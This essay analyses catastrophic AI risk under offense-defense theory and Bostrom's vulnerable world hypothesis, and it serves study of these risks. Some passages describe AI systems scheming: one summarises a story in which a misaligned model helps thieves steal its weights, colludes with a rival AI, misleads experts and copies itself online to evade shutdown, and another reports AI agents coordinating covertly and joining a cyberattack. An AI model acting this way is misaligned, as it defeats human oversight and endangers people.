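# Attack, Defense and the Risk of Catastrophe in a World of Many AIs

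## Three ways many AIs could cause catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the writing on the gravest dangers is about a single machine, far more intelligent than any human, that takes over the world. But several companies now compete at the front of the field, and people may end up living alongside many powerful AIs with different makers, owners and goals. Researchers disagree about whether that would be safer. One argument is that the answer depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how costly or difficult it is to attack successfully compared with defending.

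Writers on the subject usually have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans, while superintelligence would far exceed humans at nearly all of it.

### Misalignment, alignment and catastrophe

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how developers could produce such a system by accident. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, rewards a system for behavior its developers want. The reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers also can't be sure of a system's goal from its good behavior in training, because many different goals can produce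 the same behavior. A system might therefore do well in tests and act differently once people rely on it, and today's leading systems can often detect when they are being tested.

None of this requires malice. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose hill stands where engineers want to build a hydroelectric plant. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a reason to expect something worse than indifference in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A capable, planning AI has an incentive to gain power over people and keep it, he argues, because power will usually help it achieve whatever goals it has. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 percent, and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. Misalignment also comes in degrees. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel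 Kokotajlo and colleagues, distinguishes AIs that merely lack the goals their makers wanted from "adversarially misaligned" ones, which know that their goals differ and scheme to achieve them.

An aligned AI does what the people in charge of it intend. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses roughly this definition, which doesn't require those people's aims to be good, so an AI that faithfully helps a dictator conquer neighboring countries counts as aligned.

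"Catastrophe" here means either mass death or the permanent loss of human control. For mass death, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold at an event or set of related events that kills at least 100 million people or does comparable moral harm. Loss of control is harder to define. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarizes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as describing a situation in which at least one AI operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be expensive or impossible. Some experts call this implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter. But one runaway AI would not be a catastrophe if people could contain the damage. Carlsmith uses a higher threshold, in which nearly all of humanity permanently loses its power to AI systems. He worries about AIs imposing this loss on people who no longer control them, though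 he does not assume that humans ought to keep power forever.

Mass death and permanent loss of human control can each happen without the other. A war between states might kill hundreds of millions of people but leave the survivors in charge of their world, while AIs might take control permanently and kill few people.

### One powerful AI or many

A world is unipolar if one AI, or one actor who controls AI, holds decisive power, and multipolar if several hold comparable power. Which is more likely depends largely on how big a lead the front-runner can build and keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the lead would be large, because catching up may well be easier than advancing the frontier and companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. But they grant that AI that speeds up its own development could open a wide gap.

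Many AIs could disempower humans as thoroughly as one could. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are powerless next to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. The AIs might compete fiercely with each other, but people would still lose if they were left out of the competition. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be tenuous, whatever the number of AIs, if basically all of the most capable systems were seeking power in ways nobody intended while also driving most scientific, technological and economic growth.

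Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, however, tentatively judge in *The Polarity Problem* that people would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. Suppose each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI takes control, there is a 10 percent chance that it will be friendly. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

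How reassuring this is depends on whether the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent. If each of 20 AIs has an independent 10 percent chance, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. If the same flawed training methods produced all 20, so that either all were aligned or none were, the probability would be 10 percent, the same as with one AI. Carlsmith notes one source of correlation, which is that the difficulty of alignment will affect every developer. An aligned minority also helps only if it can protect people from the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves add that long wars among AIs could make a multipolar world more dangerous than a unipolar one.

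### The three cases

In a world of many AIs, catastrophe could come from misaligned AIs acting together against people, misaligned AIs acting separately, or aligned AIs obeying rival people or groups.

The fullest account of misaligned AIs acting together is a work of fiction, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which reworks *AI 2027* so that three American companies are about a month apart in AI development. The leading company's model, Agent-4, is adversarially misaligned and expects its makers to find out, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In China the stolen copy meets Deep-1, another misaligned model, which already does most of the work at the country's top AI company. Deep-1 is wary of Agent-4, so the two agree to something like a corporate merger, combining hundreds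 of thousands of copies of both into one entity so that neither can betray the other. Deep-1 then leads Chinese experts to doubt the American tests that had exposed Agent-4. After the United States orders its shutdown, Agent-4 spreads its weights across the internet and offers its help to the leaders of several dozen countries.

A story like this can show how such an alliance might work, but it is no evidence that AIs with different goals would find the bargain worth making. AIs have already coordinated without permission on a small scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and 700 of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), as reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI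 attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Those agents ran on one company's models and were taking the same test, so the episode is weak evidence about AIs with different makers and conflicting goals.

Now suppose the misaligned AIs never make a deal. Two companies have each deployed an AI with goals nobody intended, and both AIs want the same data centers and power plants. Neither is sure it could beat humanity, and each might wait if it were the only one. But one calculates that its rival will soon be ahead, so it seizes what it can now, cutting off the electricity that hospitals and water systems need. The rival does the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe the human role in such a conflict as that of a "civilian casualty." *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that one of two misaligned AIs might confront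 humans first to get an edge over the other, and that a single defector could draw in the rest. This is a conjecture, since the paper's formal results cover only one AI facing one human authority.

Carlsmith points out that misbehavior by many uncoordinated AI systems can add up to catastrophe even if no single system causes it. Each company that deploys a system of doubtful safety adds only a little to the danger and bears only part of the resulting harm, much as with carbon emissions.

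In the remaining case, every AI does as it is told. Two nuclear-armed states might be in a crisis over Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made. One government hears that the other's AI can now track its missile submarines. If that is true, it may soon be unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and its generals urge it to strike while it can. Rendall and colleagues take even mistaken fears of this kind seriously, because they too can make states quick to attack. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers. The officials who ask are worried about losing a race to China, and rogue AI is a separate, less urgent concern.

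Solving alignment would not remove this danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI, including preventive war and the misuse of aligned AI, and conclude that technical alignment by itself would eliminate only one, takeover by misaligned AGI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) observes that an aligned AI pursues human goals, and that when several people can use such a system, each of them might use it to try to dominate the rest of the world. The paper assumes an AI powerful enough to dominate all of humanity. If others have AIs of similar strength, the would-be conqueror has to overcome those too.

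Real events could combine these cases. The AI Futures Project's story also includes an American model, Elara-3, that looks increasingly trustworthy as testing continues, and the United States bets on it to overtake China.

### The claim about attack and defense

AIs that act together are in effect a single opponent. The threat they pose depends mainly on their combined strength relative to everyone else's, as it would with one very powerful AI. If the AIs stay divided, a misaligned AI that acts against people may also face opposition from other AIs that want the same resources, and a state that attacks its rival may face an AI about as capable as its own.

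The claim to examine is that if several AIs hold comparable power and do not act together against people, whether catastrophe follows depends on the offense-defense balance. If attacking takes clearly fewer resources than defending (an offense-dominant situation), one attacker might succeed whatever the others do. If defenders have the clear advantage (a defense-dominant situation), the others might stop the attack or make it not worth trying. Claims about the balance need to specify the attack, its target and its aim, because an AI that could easily rob a bank might find it very hard to disarm a nuclear power.

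This hypothesis still has to be tested against objections, formal models, and what is known about cybersecurity, biology and nuclear strategy. It already faces two difficulties. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that analyses of attack and defense in AI security usually compare one adversary with another, whereas in a world of many AIs, power and risk are spread across many actors with different skills and incentives. Carlsmith's accumulation of small harms also doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because it may involve no decisive attack.

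The claim does not cover one route to catastrophe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. As AI becomes better than people at working and making decisions, companies that keep humans in charge lose out to companies that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. These pressures reinforce one another, since firms can spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, and people could permanently lose control without any AI plotting to take it. One criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, even a world with excellent defenses against every kind of attack could give up control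 through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable.

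## What it means for attack or defense to have the advantage

Political scientists developed the idea of an offense-defense balance to explain wars between states. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that war becomes more likely when technology and geography make attack easy and effective. Many scholars adopted the idea, but they still disagree about how to define the balance and whether anyone can measure it. These disagreements matter for AI because two people who say that attack has the advantage can mean different things, with very different consequences.

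### Definitions of the balance

Jervis wrote that offense has the advantage when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) takes "easier" to mean lower costs and better prospects of success. He compares how well a state could expect to do if it attacked with how well it could expect to do if its rival attacked. Any change in technology or geography that makes attacking look better by comparison favors offense, while a wide sea between two states, for example, favors defense.

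Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, offers two measures of the balance between attack and defense. One is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer and subjugate a state with comparable resources. The other is how large a resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. If an aggressor had a 10 percent chance against a state with equal resources, and needed three times its victim's resources for a 50 percent chance, defense would be strong by both measures.

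Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. Readers who take the term to mean that attack is easier than defense will overestimate how dangerous his offense-dominant periods were.

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would have to spend $3 billion to take its land, the balance is 3 to 1. A higher ratio favors the defender. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that some scholars treat such a ratio as fixed, so that if a $3 billion force can just overcome a $1 billion force, a $6 billion force must just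 overcome a $2 billion one. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this assumption by tying the ratio to what the defender has deployed.

Scholars also disagree about what to count in the balance. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) distinguishes a narrow approach, which counts only technology, from broader ones that also count factors such as geography, the size of forces, domestic politics and diplomacy. Van Evera takes a broad approach and counts defensive alliances as a strength of the defense. Fearon objects that if diplomacy that prevents war counts as a defensive advantage, the claim that defensive advantages prevent war comes close to a tautology.

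The same problem could undermine the claim about AI. Whether other AIs join forces against an attacker will affect whether it wins. But if the balance includes their willingness to do so, then "catastrophe depends on the balance" means little more than "catastrophe depends on whether attackers succeed." The claim is more informative if the balance covers only the resources needed to attack and defend, and who will fight on which side is treated as a separate question.

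Fearon also warns against confusing the offense-defense balance with the balance of power. Germany's early success with tanks may have come more from working out how to use them before its opponents did than from the advantage that people often say tanks gave offense in the 1930s. By the 1970s, both sides in central Europe had tanks in large numbers, and many analysts thought that defenders had the advantage there. Likewise, if one company's AI defeated all the others because it was a year ahead, its victory would not show that attack generally has the advantage over defense.

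### Conquest, destruction and striking first

These definitions are mostly about conquest, which requires an attacker to defeat the defenders and then hold what it has taken. Destruction can be much easier. A saboteur who can wreck a power station may be unable to capture and run it. An AI trying to rule a country has to conquer it, but one trying only to get people out of the way may not.

A first-strike advantage is what an actor gains by attacking first instead of waiting for the other side to attack. Jervis treated this as one aspect of the offense-defense balance, but Garfinkel and Dafoe follow Glaser and Kaufmann in keeping it separate from the balance. The two are still related, as an example from Van Evera shows. Suppose a surprise attack would turn a state's two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. If conquest takes a three-to-one advantage, neither state can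 conquer the other before or after the attack. If it takes only 1.5 to one, the attack allows a state that was vulnerable to conquest to conquer its opponent.

It also matters whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbors. This eases the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make others feel less safe. Few weapons are easy to classify. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, gives military bridging equipment as a rare clear case, since its main use is to get an attacking army across rivers in enemy territory. The World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit offensive weapons and failed. A program that searches software for flaws would be at least as hard to classify as most weapons, because its user can either fix the flaws or exploit them.

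Nuclear weapons show why these distinctions matter, because they make conquest very hard but destruction easy. Fearon finds it difficult to imagine anyone taking over a country with secure nuclear forces as Germany took over France in 1940, and Van Evera thinks thermonuclear weapons gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. But no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack from destroying its cities, and Fearon notes that, strictly speaking, the weapons make defense impossible. Nuclear powers rely instead on their enemies' fear of retaliation to protect them.

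The advantage of striking first depends on how states deploy their weapons. A country that keeps its bombers together on exposed airfields invites a surprise attack and has reason to use them before it loses them. If its weapons can survive an attack and be used in reply, an enemy gains little from surprise. Offensive and defensive weapons can also be hard to tell apart. A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation or an enemy's missile in a first strike, so other states learn little about its owner's intentions from seeing it.

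So nuclear weapons are "defense-dominant" with respect to conquest but not destruction. For most states the difference hardly matters, because fear of retaliation deters them from attempting either. It would matter a great deal if an attacker wanted only to destroy and did not mind being destroyed.

### How growing investment can change the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens to the balance between attack and defense when both sides invest more. The question is relevant to AI because AI could multiply the number of drones an army can operate or software flaws a hacker can find without changing the basic form of the conflict.

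They start with a contest success function, a formula that gives the expected result of an attack for any combination of investments. If A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests and S is the attacker's success, then

E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the average success the attacker can expect. Success might mean square miles captured, computers disabled or simply victory, and investment might be in dollars or in weapons.

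The function gives two ways to describe the balance. Analysts can fix a level of success and find the least the attacker could spend, relative to the defender, to achieve it. Or they can fix the ratio of spending, for instance at one to one, and find how successful the attacker would be. These generalize Van Evera's two measures, and either result can change as budgets grow.

Doubling the length of a border wall, for example, can much more than double the protection it gives. A wall along half the border does little good if the enemy can go around it, while a wall along the whole border may stop the enemy altogether. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications before the Second World War, did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany's plan of attack exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defense would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

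Their software example makes the mechanism precise. A program contains N flaws that nobody has found. An attacker and a defender each search for them, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Each side's discoveries are random and independent of the other's. If the defender finds a flaw, it is of no use to the attacker. If only the attacker finds it, the attacker has a "zero day," a flaw it can exploit because the people responsible for the software don't know about it. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the expected number of zero days is

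E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the fraction that the defender misses. With ten flaws and two units of effort on each side, the attacker finds two flaws, and the defender has an 80 percent chance of missing each one. The expected number of zero days is 2 × 0.8, or 1.6. The table shows what happens as both sides' efforts grow together. The last column is a further calculation from the same assumptions, for the case where each side finds exactly as many flaws as it has units of effort.

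| Effort by each side | Fraction the defender misses | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because when each side has found only a few flaws, they are seldom the same ones. After five units each, more effort helps the defender, who has fewer flaws left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Even an attacker who puts in more effort than the defender eventually stops benefiting from it. With ten units of effort against five, the attacker finds all ten flaws and can exploit the five the defender missed. Once the defender has also found all ten, no amount of effort will produce a zero day.

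The last column shows that an attacker who needs only one flaw still has a 90 percent chance of success when the defender has found nine of the ten, whereas the chances of an attacker who needs many start to fall once the defender has found half. If one flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe, the defender is not much safer until it has found almost all of them.

The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although someone still has to write and install a fix. On the other hand, it leaves out the possibility that automated tools tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect of automation is ambiguous, but that defenders would benefit if their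 tools became good enough to find the great majority of flaws.

The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten places to attack, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and attackers need more than twice the defender's strength at a place to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each place. The attacker sends everything to one place, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. With three units each, the attacker gets 1.2 through. With five each, the defender has half a unit at each place, and even a full unit of attackers can't break through. A larger attacking army wouldn't help, because there is no room for more troops at any place.

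This pattern arises when four conditions hold. First, a defender who fully covers a point can stop the attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Third, with less investment, there are gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it is stopped at every point, but does real damage if it gets through at even one.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile it aims at, and every missile that survives hits its target. If a ship fires ten interceptors at ten missiles, two missiles get through on average. If it fires 100 at 100, 20 get through. To reverse this trend, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, but interceptors packed that closely would get in each other's way and might destroy one another. Adding missiles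 on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, might do better against a swarm of attacking drones, though they are far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

If this is right, there may be no general answer to whether AI favors attack or defense. The same tool could favor attackers when both sides use it a little and defenders when both use it a lot. An eventual advantage for defenders would not help anyone harmed by a catastrophe before then.

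### Can anyone measure the balance?

Fearon gives three reasons why it is hard to work out the balance from the weapons and methods of a given period. Several technologies usually change at once, so one would have to decide, for example, whether faster transport in the 19th century outweighed better rifles. The same technology may favor attack for one state and defense for another. And it is often unclear whether a weapon helps attackers or defenders. The usual rule is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders, but the political scientist John Mearsheimer has questioned whether more mobility favors offense even in tank warfare. Fearon concludes that measuring an overall balance in this way is virtually impossible, and notes that Jack Levy reached the same conclusion in 1984.

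Lynn-Jones also surveys critics' arguments that states misjudge the balance, that other factors matter more, that defense always has the advantage, and that states manipulate the balance to suit their strategies. At a conference on the theory at Harvard in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that scholars should give it up because it had so little empirical support.

Glaser and Kaufmann reply that critics have exaggerated the difficulty of measurement. As Fearon describes their approach, an analyst only has to estimate what forces one state would need to attack another successfully, not classify each weapon. Military planners already try to make such estimates.

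Lynn-Jones compares the balance between attack and defense to inflation. No price index measures the "true" rate, since people buy different things and the quality of goods changes, but an imperfect index still shows trends. He imagines a yearly exercise at a US Army training center in California. A defending commander gets a fixed budget to hold a position, and an attacking commander gets more and more money until the attack succeeds a set share of the time, such as 70 percent. Changes in that amount from year to year would show whether attack was becoming cheaper. Lynn-Jones admits that it would be hard to produce such figures for past eras, and impossible to recover what leaders at the time believed.

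The exercise is a good answer to the charge that the balance is meaningless, but it would measure only the cost of taking a position from an army in the desert, not the difficulty of shutting down a power grid or spreading a virus. Lynn-Jones himself wants scholars to stop looking for "the" offense-defense balance and accept that there are several, since the balance may be different for the world as a whole, a region and a pair of states. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, defined for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

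This complicates any simple claim about whether AI favors attack or defense. In a world of many AIs, defense might be easy against hacking but hard against engineered disease, and attackers can choose the method that suits them best. An average across all forms of attack would then be a poor measure of the danger. Defenders would need to be strong enough against every method that could cause a catastrophe.

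Even an accurate measure of the balance between attack and defense would not be enough to predict wars. Blagden argues that the balance affects whether a state that already has some reason to attack decides that attacking is worthwhile, but does not itself cause conflict. By the same reasoning, an advantage for attack is dangerous only if somebody wants to attack, though with enough AIs and owners it becomes harder to be confident that nobody does.

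### What the history of war shows

Fearon himself judges the balance by how wars turn out. Defense dominates if evenly matched states fight long wars of attrition that move borders very little, and offense dominates if their wars are short and decisive. By this test, defense was stronger in Europe from 1648 to 1789 than from 1815 to 1913. Armies in the earlier period spent much of their time besieging fortified towns, and the median war involving a great power lasted four years, compared with less than ten months in the later period.

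If easy conquest causes war, there should have been more wars in the later period. Fearon found fewer, using data that Levy had collected.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Average great-power battle deaths per war involving a great power | 152,000 | 38,620 |

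He suggests that strong offense can make leaders more cautious, because war becomes more of an all-or-nothing gamble. An 18th-century king who went to war might lose a fortress or two on the frontier, but after Napoleon, a ruler was more likely to be risking his throne.

For example, suppose two states divide a region, and each values its share x at √x, so that it cares more about avoiding elimination than about gaining the last few provinces. If war gives each state an even chance of winning everything or losing everything, its expected value is 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5. Holding a quarter of the region in peace has the same value, since √0.25 = 0.5, so both states prefer any division that gives each more than a quarter to war. If war is instead equally likely to end in victory, defeat or an equal split, its expected value rises to about 0.57, and each state will insist on at least 32 percent.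 The range of shares each state could hold in a peaceful bargain then shrinks from 25–75 percent to 32–68 percent.

Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that there are very few historical examples of policymakers who treated strong offense as a reason for caution. Fearon's method also has a selection problem. Blagden points out that a war happens only if at least one side thinks conditions are good enough to risk fighting. The wars in the record are therefore not a random sample, and their length may partly reflect which wars leaders chose to fight. The caution Fearon describes also depends on having something to lose. A misaligned AI that expected people to shut it down anyway might see little reason to hold back.

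Some of Fearon's evidence supports the usual view. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbors or states less than 150 miles apart by sea, as one would expect if distance helps defenders. The great powers also avoided war with one another for decades after the invention of nuclear weapons, but such wars had been growing rarer since 1495, so it is hard to know how much the weapons contributed.

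Fearon and Van Evera both think the balance between attack and defense has shifted over time. In Van Evera's account, castles gave defenders the advantage in the late Middle Ages until cannons took it away. New fortifications restored it in the 17th and 18th centuries, but the mass armies of revolutionary France shifted it to attackers by marching past the forts. Machine guns, barbed wire and railroads made defense very strong in the First World War. Fast-moving armor then weakened defense, until nuclear weapons strengthened it again.

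A skeptic could conclude from the same history that the balance rarely moves far or for long. Lynn-Jones observes that new military technologies tend to spread fairly quickly and that major powers often copy one another. If both sides soon have the new weapon and the means to counter it, weapons can become far more destructive while the relative cost of attack and defense stays about the same. On this view, we should expect AI to strengthen attackers and defenders alike.

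That may be a reasonable starting point, but it offers limited reassurance. A temporary advantage can be enough to defeat a country, as Germany's was against France in 1940, and France recovered because other countries were still fighting. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, the balance can also shift even if both sides have the same tools in the same quantities.

A deeper objection is that every war in the record was between humans. Human conquerors usually want land, cities and people to tax, and they need air, water and food as much as their victims do, so they have good reason to avoid methods that would ruin what they want or kill them too. An AI that did not need a habitable Earth could use such methods, and centuries of evidence about how hard conquest is would be of little use in judging whether anyone could stop it. This objection is strongest for an AI that can build and power its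 own machines. One that still relies on people to run its power stations and chip factories would have practical reasons to keep them alive.

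## The vulnerable world hypothesis: destruction cheap enough for a few to cause

How much easier it is to destroy than to conquer depends on what people happen to invent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if an invention let small groups or even individuals cause mass destruction.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care. They can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

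Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes," in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, some of the banned physicists would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot after a few cities had blown up. In the pessimistic one, factions would have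 fought civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody was able to build another bomb.

Physicists could not have known in advance that atomic bombs would be hard to make. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that energy is not the obstacle, since electricity equal to a one-kiloton explosion would cost only around $50,000. Experts can also underestimate what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

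### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities with which civilization is extremely likely to be devastated. The only escape is for the world to move far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." He defines this condition, which he thinks describes the world today, by three features:

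- **Limited policing.** States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
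- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual."

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, 15 percent is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Bostrom also describes a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's future. He uses the lower threshold because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies, and people might accept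 such remedies to prevent something well short of extinction.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Nielsen suggests a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He sees a range of positions between the two.

### How easy, and how harmful

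Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization under the default condition. His other types include a "safe first strike," in which powerful states have strong reasons to attack, and a technology that gives huge numbers of people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that together devastate civilization.

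A technology can be harder to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability if each use does more harm. Bostrom illustrates this with two scenarios in which five semi-skilled people must work together for a year to make a weapon. In "moderately easy nukes," they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom," the same effort produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks this would probably destroy civilization within a few years. He notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

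The attackers do not need to cooperate. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, destroying civilization might still take hundreds of bombs in hundreds of cities. One person could not organize that, but hundreds of people who had never met might each destroy one city.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

A simple multiplication captures this trade-off:

Expected deaths = population × share willing to attack × share of those who succeed × deaths per success

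*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses a similar formula for catastrophic terrorism, multiplying the rate of attempts by the success rate and the severity.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. The table uses that figure, and its other values are invented but not absurd.

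| | Easy nukes | Moderately easy nukes | Moderately easy bio-doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 8,000 individuals | 10 teams of five | 10 teams of five |
| Chance that each succeeds | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected successes | 800 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one success | nearly 100% | 65% | 65% |
| Deaths per success | 1.5 million | 50,000 | 2 billion |
| Expected deaths | 1.2 billion | 50,000 | 1.3 billion, counting only the first success |

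On these figures, 50 people with a biological weapon are about as dangerous as 8,000 with nuclear bombs. The multiplication is less useful when one success is enough for devastation. The danger then depends on the chance that anybody ever succeeds, which grows every year the weapon remains available.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models this case. If E actors can each end civilization, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the chance that civilization survives for y years is

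C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

When P is small, civilization has an even chance of lasting about 0.7 / (E × P) years. To estimate E for biotechnology, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) counts the people who had published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques over eight years, about 180,000 in all. Sotos calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a civilization-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. If the work cost $1 billion, only 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the median would rise to 251 years.

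These results depend heavily on P, which nobody has measured. If P were one in a billion instead of one in a million, civilization would survive a median of about 3,900 years with the 180,000 scientists. Extrapolating from past attacks also suggests a much lower risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on earlier research finding that chemical and biological attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. If that pattern continues, an attack has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of killing more than 5 billion people, and by the same formula about a 1 in 35,000 chance of reaching Bostrom's 1.2 billion. But the attackers in this data did not have the technology Bostrom worries about.

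The multiplication can also mislead because it assumes that willingness and ability are unrelated. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that they may be negatively correlated. People who could release a plague today are probably highly educated, with good careers and a lot to lose, and very few of them want to kill strangers. If so, multiplying the two shares overestimates the present danger. Amodei fears that AI will break the correlation by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

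Amodei takes seriously the objection that few such people would act even if they could. A plague might infect the attacker and is hard to aim, and preparing one may take months of careful work, which demands more patience than most disturbed people have. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

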